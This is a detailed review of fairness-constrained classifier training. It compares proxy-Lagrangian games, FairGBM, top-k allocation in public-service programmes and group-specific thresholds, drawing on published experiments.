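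Most methods removed much of the disparity on new data with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census, where the error rate rose most in relative terms. The reductions approach generally matched or beat the alternatives. Reweighting records before training often left a substantial disparity, and relabelling borderline records often gave a worse combination of error and disparity than other methods. Group-specific thresholds made the disparity indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes produced more errors than the reductions approach did at a similar disparity.

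This is good evidence that the gap shrinks on new people at the threshold used in training. But the plots show overall error against the size of the violation and omit each group's rates, so we can't tell from them whether the worse-off group gained.

The method remains a standard point of comparison. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, tested Fairlearn's version on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. Fairlearn's version could reach smaller gaps in selection rates than their own boosting method, but it lost more accuracy in doing so.

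### A surrogate for only one player

The reductions approach relies on an existing program to train the classifier well. Neural networks learn by gradient steps, so they need a differentiable surrogate for each rate. If both players use the surrogate, the game enforces the limit on the surrogate instead of on the rate itself.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only the model player needs a gradient of the constraint. The multiplier player just needs to know by how much the model breaks the limit, and a program can find that out by counting decisions. They therefore give the players different objectives, which they call proxy-Lagrangians:

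model player minimises: λ₀ × loss + Σ λₖ × (surrogate violation of k)

multiplier player maximises: Σ λₖ × (real violation of k)

The weights, including λ₀ on the loss itself, add up to one. If the model breaks a real limit, weight moves from the loss to that constraint. If the surrogate is too strict and the model already meets the real limit, weight moves back to the loss. The model is therefore adjusted using the surrogate, with the weight on each constraint set by the real count.

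Cotter and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset with a linear model. They required the true positive rate of each of four overlapping groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the overall true positive rate. The last two columns show this ratio on test data for the two groups that fell short under the baseline.

| Training | Models in mixture | Test error | Women | Black people |
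|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Surrogate for both players, reduced mixture | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for model player only | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Surrogate for model player only, reduced mixture | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both players used the surrogate, training overshot. The surrogate was a hinge, which treats a person the model narrowly accepts as partly rejected, so the model had to go well past the real limit to satisfy it. When the multiplier step used the real count instead, the mixture of three models came within a point of the target on new data and had the same error rate as the baseline. This is a clear relative improvement, but the results don't include the overall true positive rate, so they don't show how many more women or Black people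 with high incomes the model identified.

In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) ran a similar comparison on Bank, the dataset of clients who might open a term deposit. They divided clients into five age groups of equal size and required each group's selection rate to be no more than 2 points above the overall rate. The baseline had a test error of 9.4% and exceeded the limit by 1.5 points. The best single model from proxy-Lagrangian training had an error of 9.3% and stayed within the limit. When both players used the surrogate, the final model satisfied the constraint by predicting that nobody would open a deposit, and its error was 11.4%.

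The theory behind the proxy-Lagrangian is weaker than these results might suggest. It guarantees that the mixture will nearly meet the real limits, but that its loss will be nearly as low only as that of the best model meeting the stricter surrogate limits. It also assumes either a convex loss or a perfect optimiser. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, later proved a similar guarantee for gradient training without a perfect optimiser, but only for very wide two-layer networks.

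### Why training may not settle on one model

When the loss and the constraints are convex, the game has an equilibrium with a single model, but otherwise it may not. In the first section's example, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, every fixed weight led to either x = 0 or x = π/2. In the game, the multiplier rises while the model is at π/2, which violates the constraint, and falls while the model is at 0. The model therefore jumps between these two points and never reaches the solution in between. Depending on when training stops, the final model can be very bad.

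A mixture solves this problem only on average. Choosing each end half the time gives an average sin x of exactly 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average loss, cos x, of 0.5. The best single value of x that meets the limit has a loss of 0.87. However, half the draws from the mixture break the limit by a wide margin.

Keeping every model from a long training run is impractical, especially when the models are large neural networks. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan prove that a mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. To find such a mixture, they save a set of candidate models during training and measure each one's loss and violations. They then solve a linear programme for the probabilities that give the lowest average loss while keeping every average violation within a tolerance. Most candidates get a probability of zero. The Adult experiment had four constraints, so the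 mixture could have needed up to five models, but three were enough. The mixture of three had a lower error rate than the full set of 100 because the programme drops the poor models from early in training.

### Setting the multipliers on held-out data

A classifier can meet its fairness constraints on the training data but violate them on new people. The two-player setup also suggests a remedy for this, which Cotter and colleagues tested in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers*. They split the training data in half, fit the model on one half and let the multiplier player measure violations on the other.

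This helps because the multiplier player sets only one multiplier per constraint, while a neural network may have thousands of parameters with which to fit quirks in its data. In the theoretical versions of the method, the difference between a constraint violation on the held-out half and on new data depends on the number of constraints and the size of that half, not on the complexity of the model.

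The experiments compared this with the usual approach, in which both players use all the training data. For the first three datasets, the table shows the split-data results next to the test figures from the first section. The fourth task, on private Google data, was to decide whether two listings describe the same business. Its constraints included minimum true positive rates for 16 countries.

| Dataset | Violation: unconstrained | Violation: shared data | Violation: split data | Test error, in the same order |
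|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 14.2%, 17.3%, 19.9% |
| Adult | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6%, 15.6%, 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3%, 35.3%, 37.8% |
| Business listings | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 15.6%, 22.2%, 22.1% |

Splitting the data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets. It helped most on COMPAS, where it removed nearly all of the violation that ordinary constrained training had left. But the error rate rose by between 1.3 and 2.6 points on those three datasets, at least partly because the model had only half as much data to learn from (about 2,050 people on COMPAS).

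Cotter and colleagues used larger neural networks than Adult and COMPAS required, so that overfitting would be visible. In their simulations, the advantage of splitting the data was greatest for the largest network and smallest for a linear model. A developer with a simple model and plenty of data has less to gain from splitting, and could instead set a slightly tighter limit than necessary and check the result on held-out data.

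### Boosted trees and bank-account fraud

Banks and insurers often use boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Training adds one tree at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) builds the proxy-Lagrangian into LightGBM, a widely used program for training such models. In each round, FairGBM fits the next tree to the gradient of the loss plus the weighted surrogate violations, then updates the multipliers using counts of the actual decisions. The surrogate for a false positive is log(1 + eˢ), where s is the person's score. Limiting the difference between two groups' surrogates does not guarantee a limit on the real gap, so the method relies on the actual counts to update the multipliers.

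Cruz and colleagues ran their main test on more than 500,000 online applications for a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank allowed the model to wrongly block at most 5% of legitimate customers. The researchers constrained the false positive rate to be equal across age groups and measured how much of the fraud each model caught. A second test used ACSIncome, a set of 1.6 million US survey records with the same task as Adult, and aimed for equal true positive rates for men and women. A fairness score of 100% means the groups have equal rates.

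| Method | Fraud: fairness | Fraud caught | Income: fairness | Income: accuracy | Income: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, unconstrained | 66.6% | 61.1% | 74.6% | 81.1% | 4.6 hours |
| FairGBM | 87.5% | 65.9% | 99.3% | 81.7% | 9.9 hours |
| Fairlearn, exponentiated gradient | – | – | 93.8% | 81.6% | 99.4 hours |
| Fairlearn, grid search | 98.4% | 23.7% | 65.8% | 81.8% | 43.8 hours |
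| Fairlearn, random search | 84.6% | 37.4% | 41.5% | 77.5% | 37.1 hours |

FairGBM seems both fairer and better at catching fraud than the unconstrained program, but its advantage in catching fraud comes partly from how Cruz and colleagues chose the models. They trained 100 versions of each kind with different settings, then repeatedly drew 20 at random and kept the one with the best score, weighted three quarters for performance and one quarter for fairness. The LightGBM row therefore shows models chosen partly for their fairness. When performance counted for 95% of the score, FairGBM was still fairer, but the two caught statistically similar amounts of fraud. The safer conclusion is that the constraint made the model much fairer without measurably reducing the fraud it caught.

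This result also means that the model blocked fewer legitimate customers in the worse-treated group. The comparison holds the overall false positive rate at 5%, so with two age groups, the gap can't close merely because the model blocks more customers in the better-treated group. The main reservation is that most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, and the data are private.

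The exponentiated-gradient method has no fraud result because its mixture produces only yes-or-no decisions, each with a built-in threshold of one half. Without a score, the bank can't move the threshold to the point where it blocks 5% of legitimate customers. An agency that has to fill a fixed number of places would have the same problem. Grid search produces a model with scores, but it caught little more than a third as much fraud as FairGBM.

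On ACSIncome, two of the Fairlearn methods produced less fair models than the unconstrained baseline. Both methods search over multipliers without adjusting them in response to violations, and the selection rule gave most weight to accuracy. A method designed with a fairness constraint can thus produce a less fair model than ordinary training. On four other prediction tasks from the same survey, FairGBM had the best trade-off in one and tied with the exponentiated-gradient method in the other three.

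### Random decisions about identical people

A random mixture can give two people with identical records different decisions, which is the most obvious objection to using one. In the worked example, the mixture always accepts types 1 and 3, always rejects type 4, and accepts type 2 applicants 55% of the time. A rejected type 2 applicant can fairly complain that nothing in their application explains the result. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan acknowledge that random classifiers are often unacceptable in real applications.

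One reply is that the alternative may be worse for the people concerned. The best single classifier within the 10-point limit rejects all 21 type 2 applicants, 12 of whom are qualified. The lottery gives each of them a better than even chance of acceptance. It also affects only the applicants on whom the classifiers disagree, about a tenth of the total in this case.

A bank can store, test and document three models much more easily than 100, but reducing the mixture to a few models doesn't remove the lottery. The worked example has only two models, and they disagree about 21 people.

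The developer can remove the randomness in several ways, but each has a drawback. The developer could draw one classifier at the start and use it for everyone, which treats identical people alike. The gap would then be either 15 points or 4, and the 10-point limit would hold only on average across the possible draws. A majority vote is also deterministic, but in the example the second classifier has the larger share and always wins, so the gap is 15 points, which exceeds the limit.

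The more promising option is to choose one good model from those that training produces. Agarwal and colleagues did this with a grid search, which tries many values of the multipliers and trains one classifier for each. It sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but it performed almost as well as the full mixture on test data. The search takes much more computation with more groups, since four groups require a three-dimensional grid for demographic parity and a six-dimensional one for equalised odds. On the Bank data, the best single model from the proxy-Lagrangian had a slightly lower test error than either mixture. Both options require few extra resources with boosted trees, because a model with 500 trees already contains every earlier model in the sequence. FairGBM can therefore run the full mixture without storing anything extra, though Cruz and colleagues note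 that the final model alone often performs about as well.

A single model chosen this way no longer has the theoretical guarantee. The guarantee is so loose that losing it matters little in practice, provided the developer checks the model's gap and each group's error rates on data not used for training or selection.

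## Four public-service targeting problems

Public programmes often have a fixed number of places, so they rank everyone by score and take the k highest, a rule called top-k selection. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested a fairness constraint under this rule on four problems. They used the version of Zafar and colleagues' covariance method that limits the gap in false negative rates between groups. The constraint narrowed the gap slightly in three problems and widened it in the fourth. Group-specific thresholds removed most of the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy.

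### The programmes and their data

Three of the problems came from work with government agencies. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to people who were likely to return to jail. Housing inspectors in San Jose, California, couldn't visit every apartment building each year, so they wanted to reach the dangerous ones first. El Salvador's education ministry had programmes for students at risk of dropping out, but couldn't afford to include all of them.

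The researchers built the fourth problem themselves from public data so that others could repeat the analysis. The data came from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies. The hypothetical programme would help teachers whose requests were likely to go unfunded.

| | Johnson County | San Jose | El Salvador | DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | Jail booking within 12 months | Housing violation within a year | Student doesn't return next year | Request not fully funded within 4 months |
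| Records | 61,192 people | 4,593 properties | 801,242 students | 210,310 requests |
| Features | 3,465 | 1,657 | 220 | 319 |
| Share with the outcome | 12% | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Places (k) | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups differ in | Race | Neighbourhood income | Age for grade | School poverty |
| Length of time block | 4 months | 2 months | 1 year | 3 months |
| Test cohorts | 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

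The cohort counts come from a companion paper by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, which also defines the groups. In Johnson County, the main comparison was between white and non-white people. San Jose's neighbourhoods were divided at a median income of $55,000. Over-age students in El Salvador were at least two standard deviations older than the average for their grade. For DonorsChoose, the dividing line was a 65% rate of free or reduced-price school lunches.

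The researchers trained a large set of models on cases up to a certain date, then used the next cohort to pick the best model and set any group-specific thresholds. They retrained with that cohort included and measured the results on the following cohort. Then they moved all the dates forward and repeated the process. This is a harder test than the random splits in most of the experiments described so far, because policies and populations change between the training and test periods, as they would after an agency started using the model.

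The measure of accuracy was precision, the share of selected cases that turned out to have the predicted outcome. The models were useful by this standard. In three of the problems, precision was about twice the outcome's rate in the whole population, and in Johnson County it was more than four times that rate.

Lamba and colleagues measured fairness by comparing recall (the true positive rate) across groups, arguing that a programme offering help does most harm when it misses people who need it. They reported the ratio of one group's recall to the other's, which makes sense when places are scarce. In El Salvador, roughly 75,000 of the about 300,000 students in a yearly cohort would drop out. With 10,000 places, even a perfect list would reach only 13% of these dropouts, and a list with 50% precision would reach about 7%. With recall that low, even a large relative disparity would be a difference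 of only a few percentage points.

### Results for the constraint and its alternatives

Lamba and colleagues report that models chosen only for precision had recall disparities of 30% to 100% across the four problems. Rodolfa and colleagues report 50% to 250% for the same four, with the largest disparity in El Salvador. The El Salvador figures are the least certain because it had only five test cohorts, one of which already had a low disparity. In San Jose the baseline favoured higher-income areas, and in Johnson County it favoured white people.

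The constraint required the groups' false negative rates to be almost equal, with a slack of 0.0001. Because recall is one minus the false negative rate, this should also have equalised recall. But it reduced the recall disparity only slightly in three problems and noticeably increased it in El Salvador.

These results don't fully isolate the effect of the constraint. The baseline was whichever model had the best precision, and the candidates included random forests and boosted trees, whereas Zafar's method was designed mainly for linear models. In a closer comparison for Johnson County, in the supplement to the companion paper, taking the top 500 from the constrained score balanced recall no better than taking them from the unconstrained score.

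Simpler methods were also unreliable:

- **Deleting the group column** made the models somewhat fairer for DonorsChoose and El Salvador, with a moderate loss of precision in El Salvador. It had no effect in San Jose and made the Johnson County models slightly less fair.
- **Resampling the training data** helped in many versions for DonorsChoose and El Salvador, but none of the six schemes produced fair results in San Jose or Johnson County. One scheme led the DonorsChoose model to select nobody from the protected group.
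- **Choosing a fairer model from the existing set** removed the disparity for DonorsChoose but gave up nearly half the precision. In Johnson County, the average recall ratio was still 1.27 after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose the disparity didn't shrink at all.

Group-specific thresholds improved fairness in all four problems and removed the disparity in most cases. They also worked when applied to the constrained models, but the results were no more accurate than with thresholds on an ordinary model, so constrained training added no benefit.

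### A constraint at the wrong threshold

Lamba and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the cut-off used in training and the one the agency uses. Training applies the constraint at the model's decision boundary, usually a predicted probability of 0.5, but the agency sets its cut-off so that exactly k cases are above it. Training does not ensure equal recall at that cut-off.

Suppose each group has four people who need help. Those in group A score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and those in group B score 0.7, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.4. Everyone who doesn't need help scores below 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the model identifies three of the four in each group, so recall is 75% in both and equal opportunity holds. But if the program has only two places and gives them to the people with the highest scores, both go to group A.

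| Places | Lowest score selected | Recall, group A | Recall, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 (same as a threshold of 0.5) | 0.55 | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 75% | 100% |

The gap can favour either group, depending on the number of places. With seven places, the cut-off is below the training boundary. This can happen in practice when the outcome is rare and few people score above 0.5.

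Zafar's surrogate doesn't prevent this problem. It ignores correct decisions, so group A's true positives can score far higher than group B's without breaking the constraint. In San Jose, 43% of properties had a violation, but the programme could select only about 11% of properties, so the cut-off was probably well above the decision boundary, among scores that the constraint didn't affect.

Group-specific thresholds solve the problem at the cut-off. The method takes a past cohort whose outcomes are known and calculates what recall each person's group would have if the list stopped with that person. It then sorts everyone from both groups together by that figure and fills the k places from the lowest figure upwards. In the example, the first person in each group has a figure of 25%, so with two places the method selects the people who scored 0.9 and 0.7. Recall is then 25% in both groups,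 and the list still contains two people who need help. Recall can only rise as a list gets longer, so apart from ties only one division of the k places equalises it. For the next cohort, the agency keeps each group's number of places instead of the score thresholds, because scores can drift and the total must stay at k.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Lamba and colleagues report recall only at the top-k cut-off, so the constraint may already have failed at its own decision boundary. Lohaus and colleagues showed that the covariance method can fail this way.

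### Evidence from other thresholds

Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, tested the threshold problem more directly on the COMPAS data. They trained models with and without Zafar's equalised odds constraint and moved the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. In the table, the gap is the average of the differences between groups in true positive and false positive rates, and the spread is the largest gap minus the smallest over that range.

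| Model | Accuracy | Gap at the default threshold | Spread of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained logistic model | 68.4% | 18.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Zafar's constraint | 63.2% | 12.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Logistic model with a penalty on score distributions | 62.7% | 11.7 points | 7.7 points |

The constraint reduced the gap at the default threshold but made the gap more sensitive to the choice of threshold, which supports Lamba and colleagues' explanation. However, the unconstrained model generally had the larger gap across the range, so on COMPAS the constraint was still better than no constraint after a moderate change of threshold. The pattern didn't extend to demographic parity, where Zafar's constraint reduced both the gap and its spread, although accuracy fell to 57.4%.

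The last row of the table shows Chen and Wu's own method, which penalises differences between the groups' whole score distributions. For equalised odds, it compares people who have the same label, because matching their distributions would equalise recall at any top-k cut-off. The method estimates each distribution with a smoothed histogram, and the penalty grows as the two histograms diverge. A version that used only the mean and variance of the scores, with a kernel model, cut the spread to 4.0 points and the gap to 9.6 points at 62.9% accuracy.

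All of these models were more than five points less accurate than the baseline. In Zafar's own COMPAS experiment, where the model could use race as a feature, the constraint lowered accuracy by less than one point. Chen and Wu also split their data at random and didn't test a fixed number of places, so the distribution penalty is promising for top-k selection but has no direct evidence yet.

### The cost in precision and who gains

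Rodolfa and colleagues looked more closely at how group-specific thresholds affect precision. They first adjusted every model in the Johnson County set for a single test period. The average change in precision was −0.0006, or less than one person on a list of 500. The standard deviation was 0.0087, or about four people.

The difference in precision across all the test cohorts was below one percentage point in each of the four problems. On the El Salvador list, that is fewer than 100 of the 10,000 students. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. A test on five to ten cohorts could easily miss a small loss of precision, so the size of the differences is better evidence than the p-values.

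The worse-off group therefore gained. If precision and the number of places stay the same, the list still contains the same number of people who need help. Suppose each group has 100 such people and the original list reaches 40 in group A and 20 in group B. Equal recall with the same total means reaching 30 in each. The new list reaches ten more people in group B, so this isn't levelling down, but it reaches ten fewer people in group A who also needed help. Only more places or a more accurate model could avoid that loss.

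The results were less stable for small groups. In Johnson County, white people's recall had been 40% to 100% higher than Black people's, and thresholds brought the ratio close to one. The ratio between white and Hispanic people also improved but varied more over time, since Hispanic people made up only about 11% of each cohort. A more complicated method, which picked the best model for each group separately, did worse for Hispanic people. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that it overestimated precision for the small group and so gave that group too few places. When they resampled the data to make the Hispanic share larger, this method matched the thresholds at shares above 20%.

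Rodolfa and colleagues think the loss of accuracy is small partly because help is scarce. When an agency can help only a small fraction of those in need, the people just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it. If 55% of the last 20 people selected from group A need help, and 50% of the next 20 in group B do, swapping them loses only one correct selection. With more places, the cut-off falls to a part of the ranking where fewer people need help, and equalising recall may take larger changes. They also expect a larger loss of accuracy where the model predicts much less well for one group.

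Other researchers agree only in part. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) measured how much precision fair allocation lost at different selection rates. The loss was greatest at low selection rates on Adult, COMPAS and two image datasets, at medium rates on a Dutch census, and at high rates on the law school data. Fair allocation kept nearly all its precision at low selection rates only when the model was good enough and the outcome was much more common than the places available. This was the case in El Salvador, which could select about 3% of students when 25% would drop out, and in San Jose, which could select about 11% of properties when 43% had violations.

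The loss from a fairness constraint is not guaranteed to be small either. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) compare fair allocation with allocation purely by expected benefit, and show that the loss from some fairness definitions can be unbounded. They propose a variant of equal opportunity with a bounded loss. The result for the four programmes is therefore good evidence about similar programmes, but an agency with different data should measure the loss on its own data.

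### Limits of the comparison

Lamba and colleagues tested only one in-processing method, so their results are weak evidence about in-processing as a whole. They left out Fairlearn because its main method gives no scores to rank. In separate work on the DonorsChoose data, they tried drawing k cases at random from those that method accepted, and this performed poorly. If a classifier accepts 5,000 requests and there are 1,000 places, a random draw has, on average, the precision of all 5,000 instead of the higher precision of the best 1,000. The draw also keeps the ratio of the groups' recalls unchanged on average, so it loses precision more than fairness. They could have included Fairlearn's grid search, although its constraint would also apply at the wrong threshold.

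The four programmes all offer help or protection. In punitive settings, false positives matter more, and the groups' false positive rates may respond differently to a change of threshold. In the closest counterexample, the bank fraud test by Cruz and colleagues, the constraint worked because FairGBM can apply it at the operating point the bank uses. They write that the same approach can handle a fixed budget of positive decisions, but the fraud test used a limit on the false positive rate. The fraud result suggests that constrained training had trouble in the four public programmes because the constraint wasn't applied at the operating point used for decisions, and that it can work when developers apply it there.

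Equal recall on the list also doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Lamba and colleagues note that caseworkers may override the model more often for some people than for others, and that after-school tutoring does little for students who have to work in the afternoon.

### Constrained methods built for top-k selection

Building the cut-off into training is hard because the models that select exactly k people form separate regions in the space of possible models. To move between regions, training has to pass through models that select too many or too few people. In slides from October 2022, *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, Ghani still described current in-processing methods as poorly suited to top-k selection.

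Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, propose a method that moves the cut-off along with the model. At each stage of training, it estimates the threshold λ that solves:

minimise (K + δ)λ/N + (1/N) Σ max(0, sᵢ − λ) over λ

Here sᵢ is the score of item i, N is the number of items and δ is between 0 and 1. Raising λ slightly adds (K + δ)/N to the total per unit of increase and subtracts 1/N for each item that scores above λ. The total therefore falls while at least K + 1 items score above λ and rises once only K do, so the solution is the score in position K + 1. In the example with two places, λ is 0.7, and only the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are above it.

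Training uses a smoothed version of this problem and replaces the sharp cut at λ with a smooth curve. The fairness penalty grows with the gap between the groups' average exposure within the top K, where higher-scoring items get more exposure.

The method produced better rankings than earlier in-processing methods at the same level of unfairness, in tests on MovieLens and Netflix film ratings with lists of 50 to 200 films. The groups were kinds of film, such as horror and non-horror, or films from before and after 1990. The penalty averages exposure over every film in a group, whether or not the user would like it, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equal recall. The comparison included only in-processing methods, so it doesn't show whether this one can match group-specific thresholds.

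Another approach is to find a single set of weights that gives a fair top-k list. In an example from *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026), an admissions officer scores applicants on grades, test results and essays, then looks for a small change in the weights that brings the make-up of the selected group closer to that of the applicants. Unlike group-specific thresholds, one formula for everyone avoids the legal risk of using different criteria for different groups. But the target is again proportional representation, which ignores who needs the place. According to *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025), the search also becomes much slower as features are added, which is a serious obstacle for data like Johnson County's, with 3,465 features.

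These constrained training methods deal with the mismatch that Lamba and colleagues identified, but they haven't yet been shown to equalise recall for a fixed number of places as well as group-specific thresholds do. The DonorsChoose data and the code for all four projects are public, so developers of new methods could test this directly.

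## Eleven thousand models on US survey data

Group-specific thresholds also did best in a much larger comparison, which included several methods of constrained training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on US survey data. Constrained training produced smaller gaps between groups than ordinary training. But Cruz and Hardt could match or beat every constrained model, at every size of gap, by adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model. The two had opposing stakes in the result, since Hardt had helped invent the thresholding method and Cruz had led the development of FairGBM, one of the methods it beat.

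### The tasks and the methods

Five of the six datasets come from the 2018 American Community Survey, a very large US Census survey. The sixth, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), has 49,075 records and is used to predict who will use medical services at least ten times in a year.

Cruz and Hardt used four kinds of model: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each kind without a fairness method and with each of five fairness methods that would work with it. Two of the five change the data before training. One removes the correlation between the features and group membership, and the other learns a new description of each person that is meant to hide the group. The other three are exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM. This gave 20 combinations, including the four without a fairness method. They trained each combination 50 times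 with randomly drawn settings, which made 1,000 models per scenario.

Of the 11 scenarios, five used the census tasks with four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and Other), five used the same tasks with only White and Black respondents, and one used MEPS with three groups. The fairness criterion was equalised odds, and the gap was the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

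The study left out COMPAS because other researchers had found serious problems in how its data were collected, and German Credit because it is small and dates from the 1970s. The census datasets are far larger, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. But no agency allocates resources based on predicted commute time, so the results show how well the methods work on realistic data, not how they affected people in a real programme.

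### Unequal models and unequal slack

Earlier studies often found that constrained training beat group-specific thresholds. Cruz and Hardt trace this to two errors. The studies compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could win because its underlying scores were more accurate. They also compared methods at different levels of slack, the gap in error rates allowed between groups. Developers usually set group thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, whereas constrained training usually leaves a small gap, which reduces accuracy less.

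Some invented figures show how this can mislead. Model A is an ordinary model, and model B is the product of constrained training.

| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 82.0% | 38 points |
| A, thresholds set for exactly equal error rates | 79.0% | 0 points |
| B, as trained | 81.0% | 5 points |
| B, unprocessed | 81.6% | 36 points |
| A, thresholds set with 5 points of slack | 81.3% | 5 points |

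Comparing only the second and third rows would wrongly suggest that constrained training adds two points of accuracy. Unprocessing takes B's scores and chooses new thresholds for each group to minimize errors, regardless of fairness. The fourth row shows the resulting unconstrained version of B. It is less accurate than A, so A has the better scores. When A is then given the same slack as B, A is also more accurate.

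Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model, so it doesn't bias the comparison. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated in each group, meaning that about 70% of the people in any group with a score of 0.7 have a positive label. The usual threshold of 0.5 therefore already minimises errors in every group.

For each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on a validation set and picked the most accurate, without considering fairness. They then adjusted that model's thresholds for every level of slack, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on a separate test set.

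### Smaller gaps, but no better than thresholds

In the first comparison, with ordinary models, constrained training worked. Ordinary models clustered at high accuracy and large gaps. On ACSIncome, the models from exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had much smaller gaps, with little or no overlap between the two clusters. These were also the two best fairness methods overall. The methods that change the data did worse, and the one that learns a new description of each person reduced the gap only with a large loss of accuracy.

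Constrained training showed no advantage over adjusted thresholds. In all 11 scenarios, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. The intervals were wide on MEPS, the smallest dataset, so a modest advantage for some other method could have gone unnoticed there.

When Cruz and Hardt unprocessed the models from exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, the models' accuracy and gaps became similar to those of ordinary models. This suggests that the constrained models' scores were about as informative as ordinary ones, and that a developer could add or remove most of the constraint's effect after training by moving thresholds.

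| Task | To predict | Best accuracy, four groups | Training of that model | Gap of most accurate model, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income | 82.1% | Ordinary | 16 points |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Health insurance coverage | 80.8% | Ordinary | Under 10 points |
| ACSTravelTime | Commuting time | 71.3% | Correlation removal | Under 10 points |
| ACSMobility | Change of address | 77.0% | Grid search | Under 1 point |
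| ACSEmployment | Employment | 83.1% | Correlation removal | Under 1 point |

The size of the gap depended heavily on the number of groups. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four groups but only 16 with two. This is partly because the gap is the largest difference between any two groups, and four groups make six pairs instead of one. On two of the tasks, the gap between White and Black respondents was below one point without any correction, and Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two-group versions to test fairness methods.

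The best model in every task used boosted trees, but on three of the five tasks it came from a fairness method. This is weaker evidence for those methods than it may seem, because the comparison included 50 ordinary boosted-tree models in each scenario and 250 from fairness methods. If all had been equally good, a fairness method would be expected to win five times out of six. Cruz and Hardt also point out that some fairness methods use far more computing time, which may itself improve accuracy. They removed the fairness adjustment before choosing the winner, so these models won because their scores were better. For those three tasks, the headline result is that a developer should find the most accurate scores by any available means, including fairness methods, and then set the thresholds.

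Setting thresholds also takes less time than constrained training. On ACSIncome, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. FairGBM added relatively little time on most of the tasks, and finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were ready. With thresholds, one trained model also covers every level of slack, whereas constrained training must be rerun whenever the developer changes the limit.

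The study reports accuracy and gaps but not each group's error rates. It therefore can't show whether the worse-off group gained, under either approach.

### What exact equality costs

Equalised odds can be a harsh requirement when the scores are more accurate for one group than for another. For example, suppose that among the 200 applicants from the first section, the score could identify 80% of the qualified people in group A but only 72% in group B at a false positive rate of 20%. No threshold would bring group B to 80% without more false positives, so exact equality at that false positive rate would require lowering group A to 72%.

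A threshold alone can't do that, because a stricter one would also lower group A's false positive rate. The agency has to make some decisions at random. For example, it could ignore the scores of 13% of group A and accept a fifth of those people by lottery. Group A's false positive rate stays at 20%, but its true positive rate falls to 72%, so about five of its 60 qualified members lose their places, which is an example of levelling down. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the method, showed that exact equalised odds limits every group to the performance that the score achieves for the group it serves worst. They saw this as an incentive for developers to build better models for that group.

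Allowing a small gap between groups can remove the need to randomize decisions. If the groups' rates can differ by up to five percentage points, a slightly stricter threshold could give group A, say, a 77% true positive rate and a 16% false positive rate, both within five points of group B's.

Finding the best thresholds with slack was harder than finding them for exact equality, and popular software didn't offer it. Cruz and Hardt solved it with a linear programme. For each group, the possible pairs of false positive and true positive rates form a convex region, bounded by the curve that the score traces as its threshold moves. The programme picks one point in each region so as to minimise:

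(cost of a false positive) × P(negative) × FPR + (cost of a false negative) × P(positive) × (1 − TPR)

Here FPR and TPR are the rates for the whole population. Under the constraint, no two groups may differ by more than the slack on either rate. Standard solvers handle this kind of problem quickly, and Cruz and Hardt released the code as a package called error-parity.

### Why the best fair rule is a threshold

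Theory had long suggested this result. A person's true risk is the probability that their label is positive, given all their features and their group. If a developer knew everyone's true risk, no other use of the features could improve a fair decision rule.

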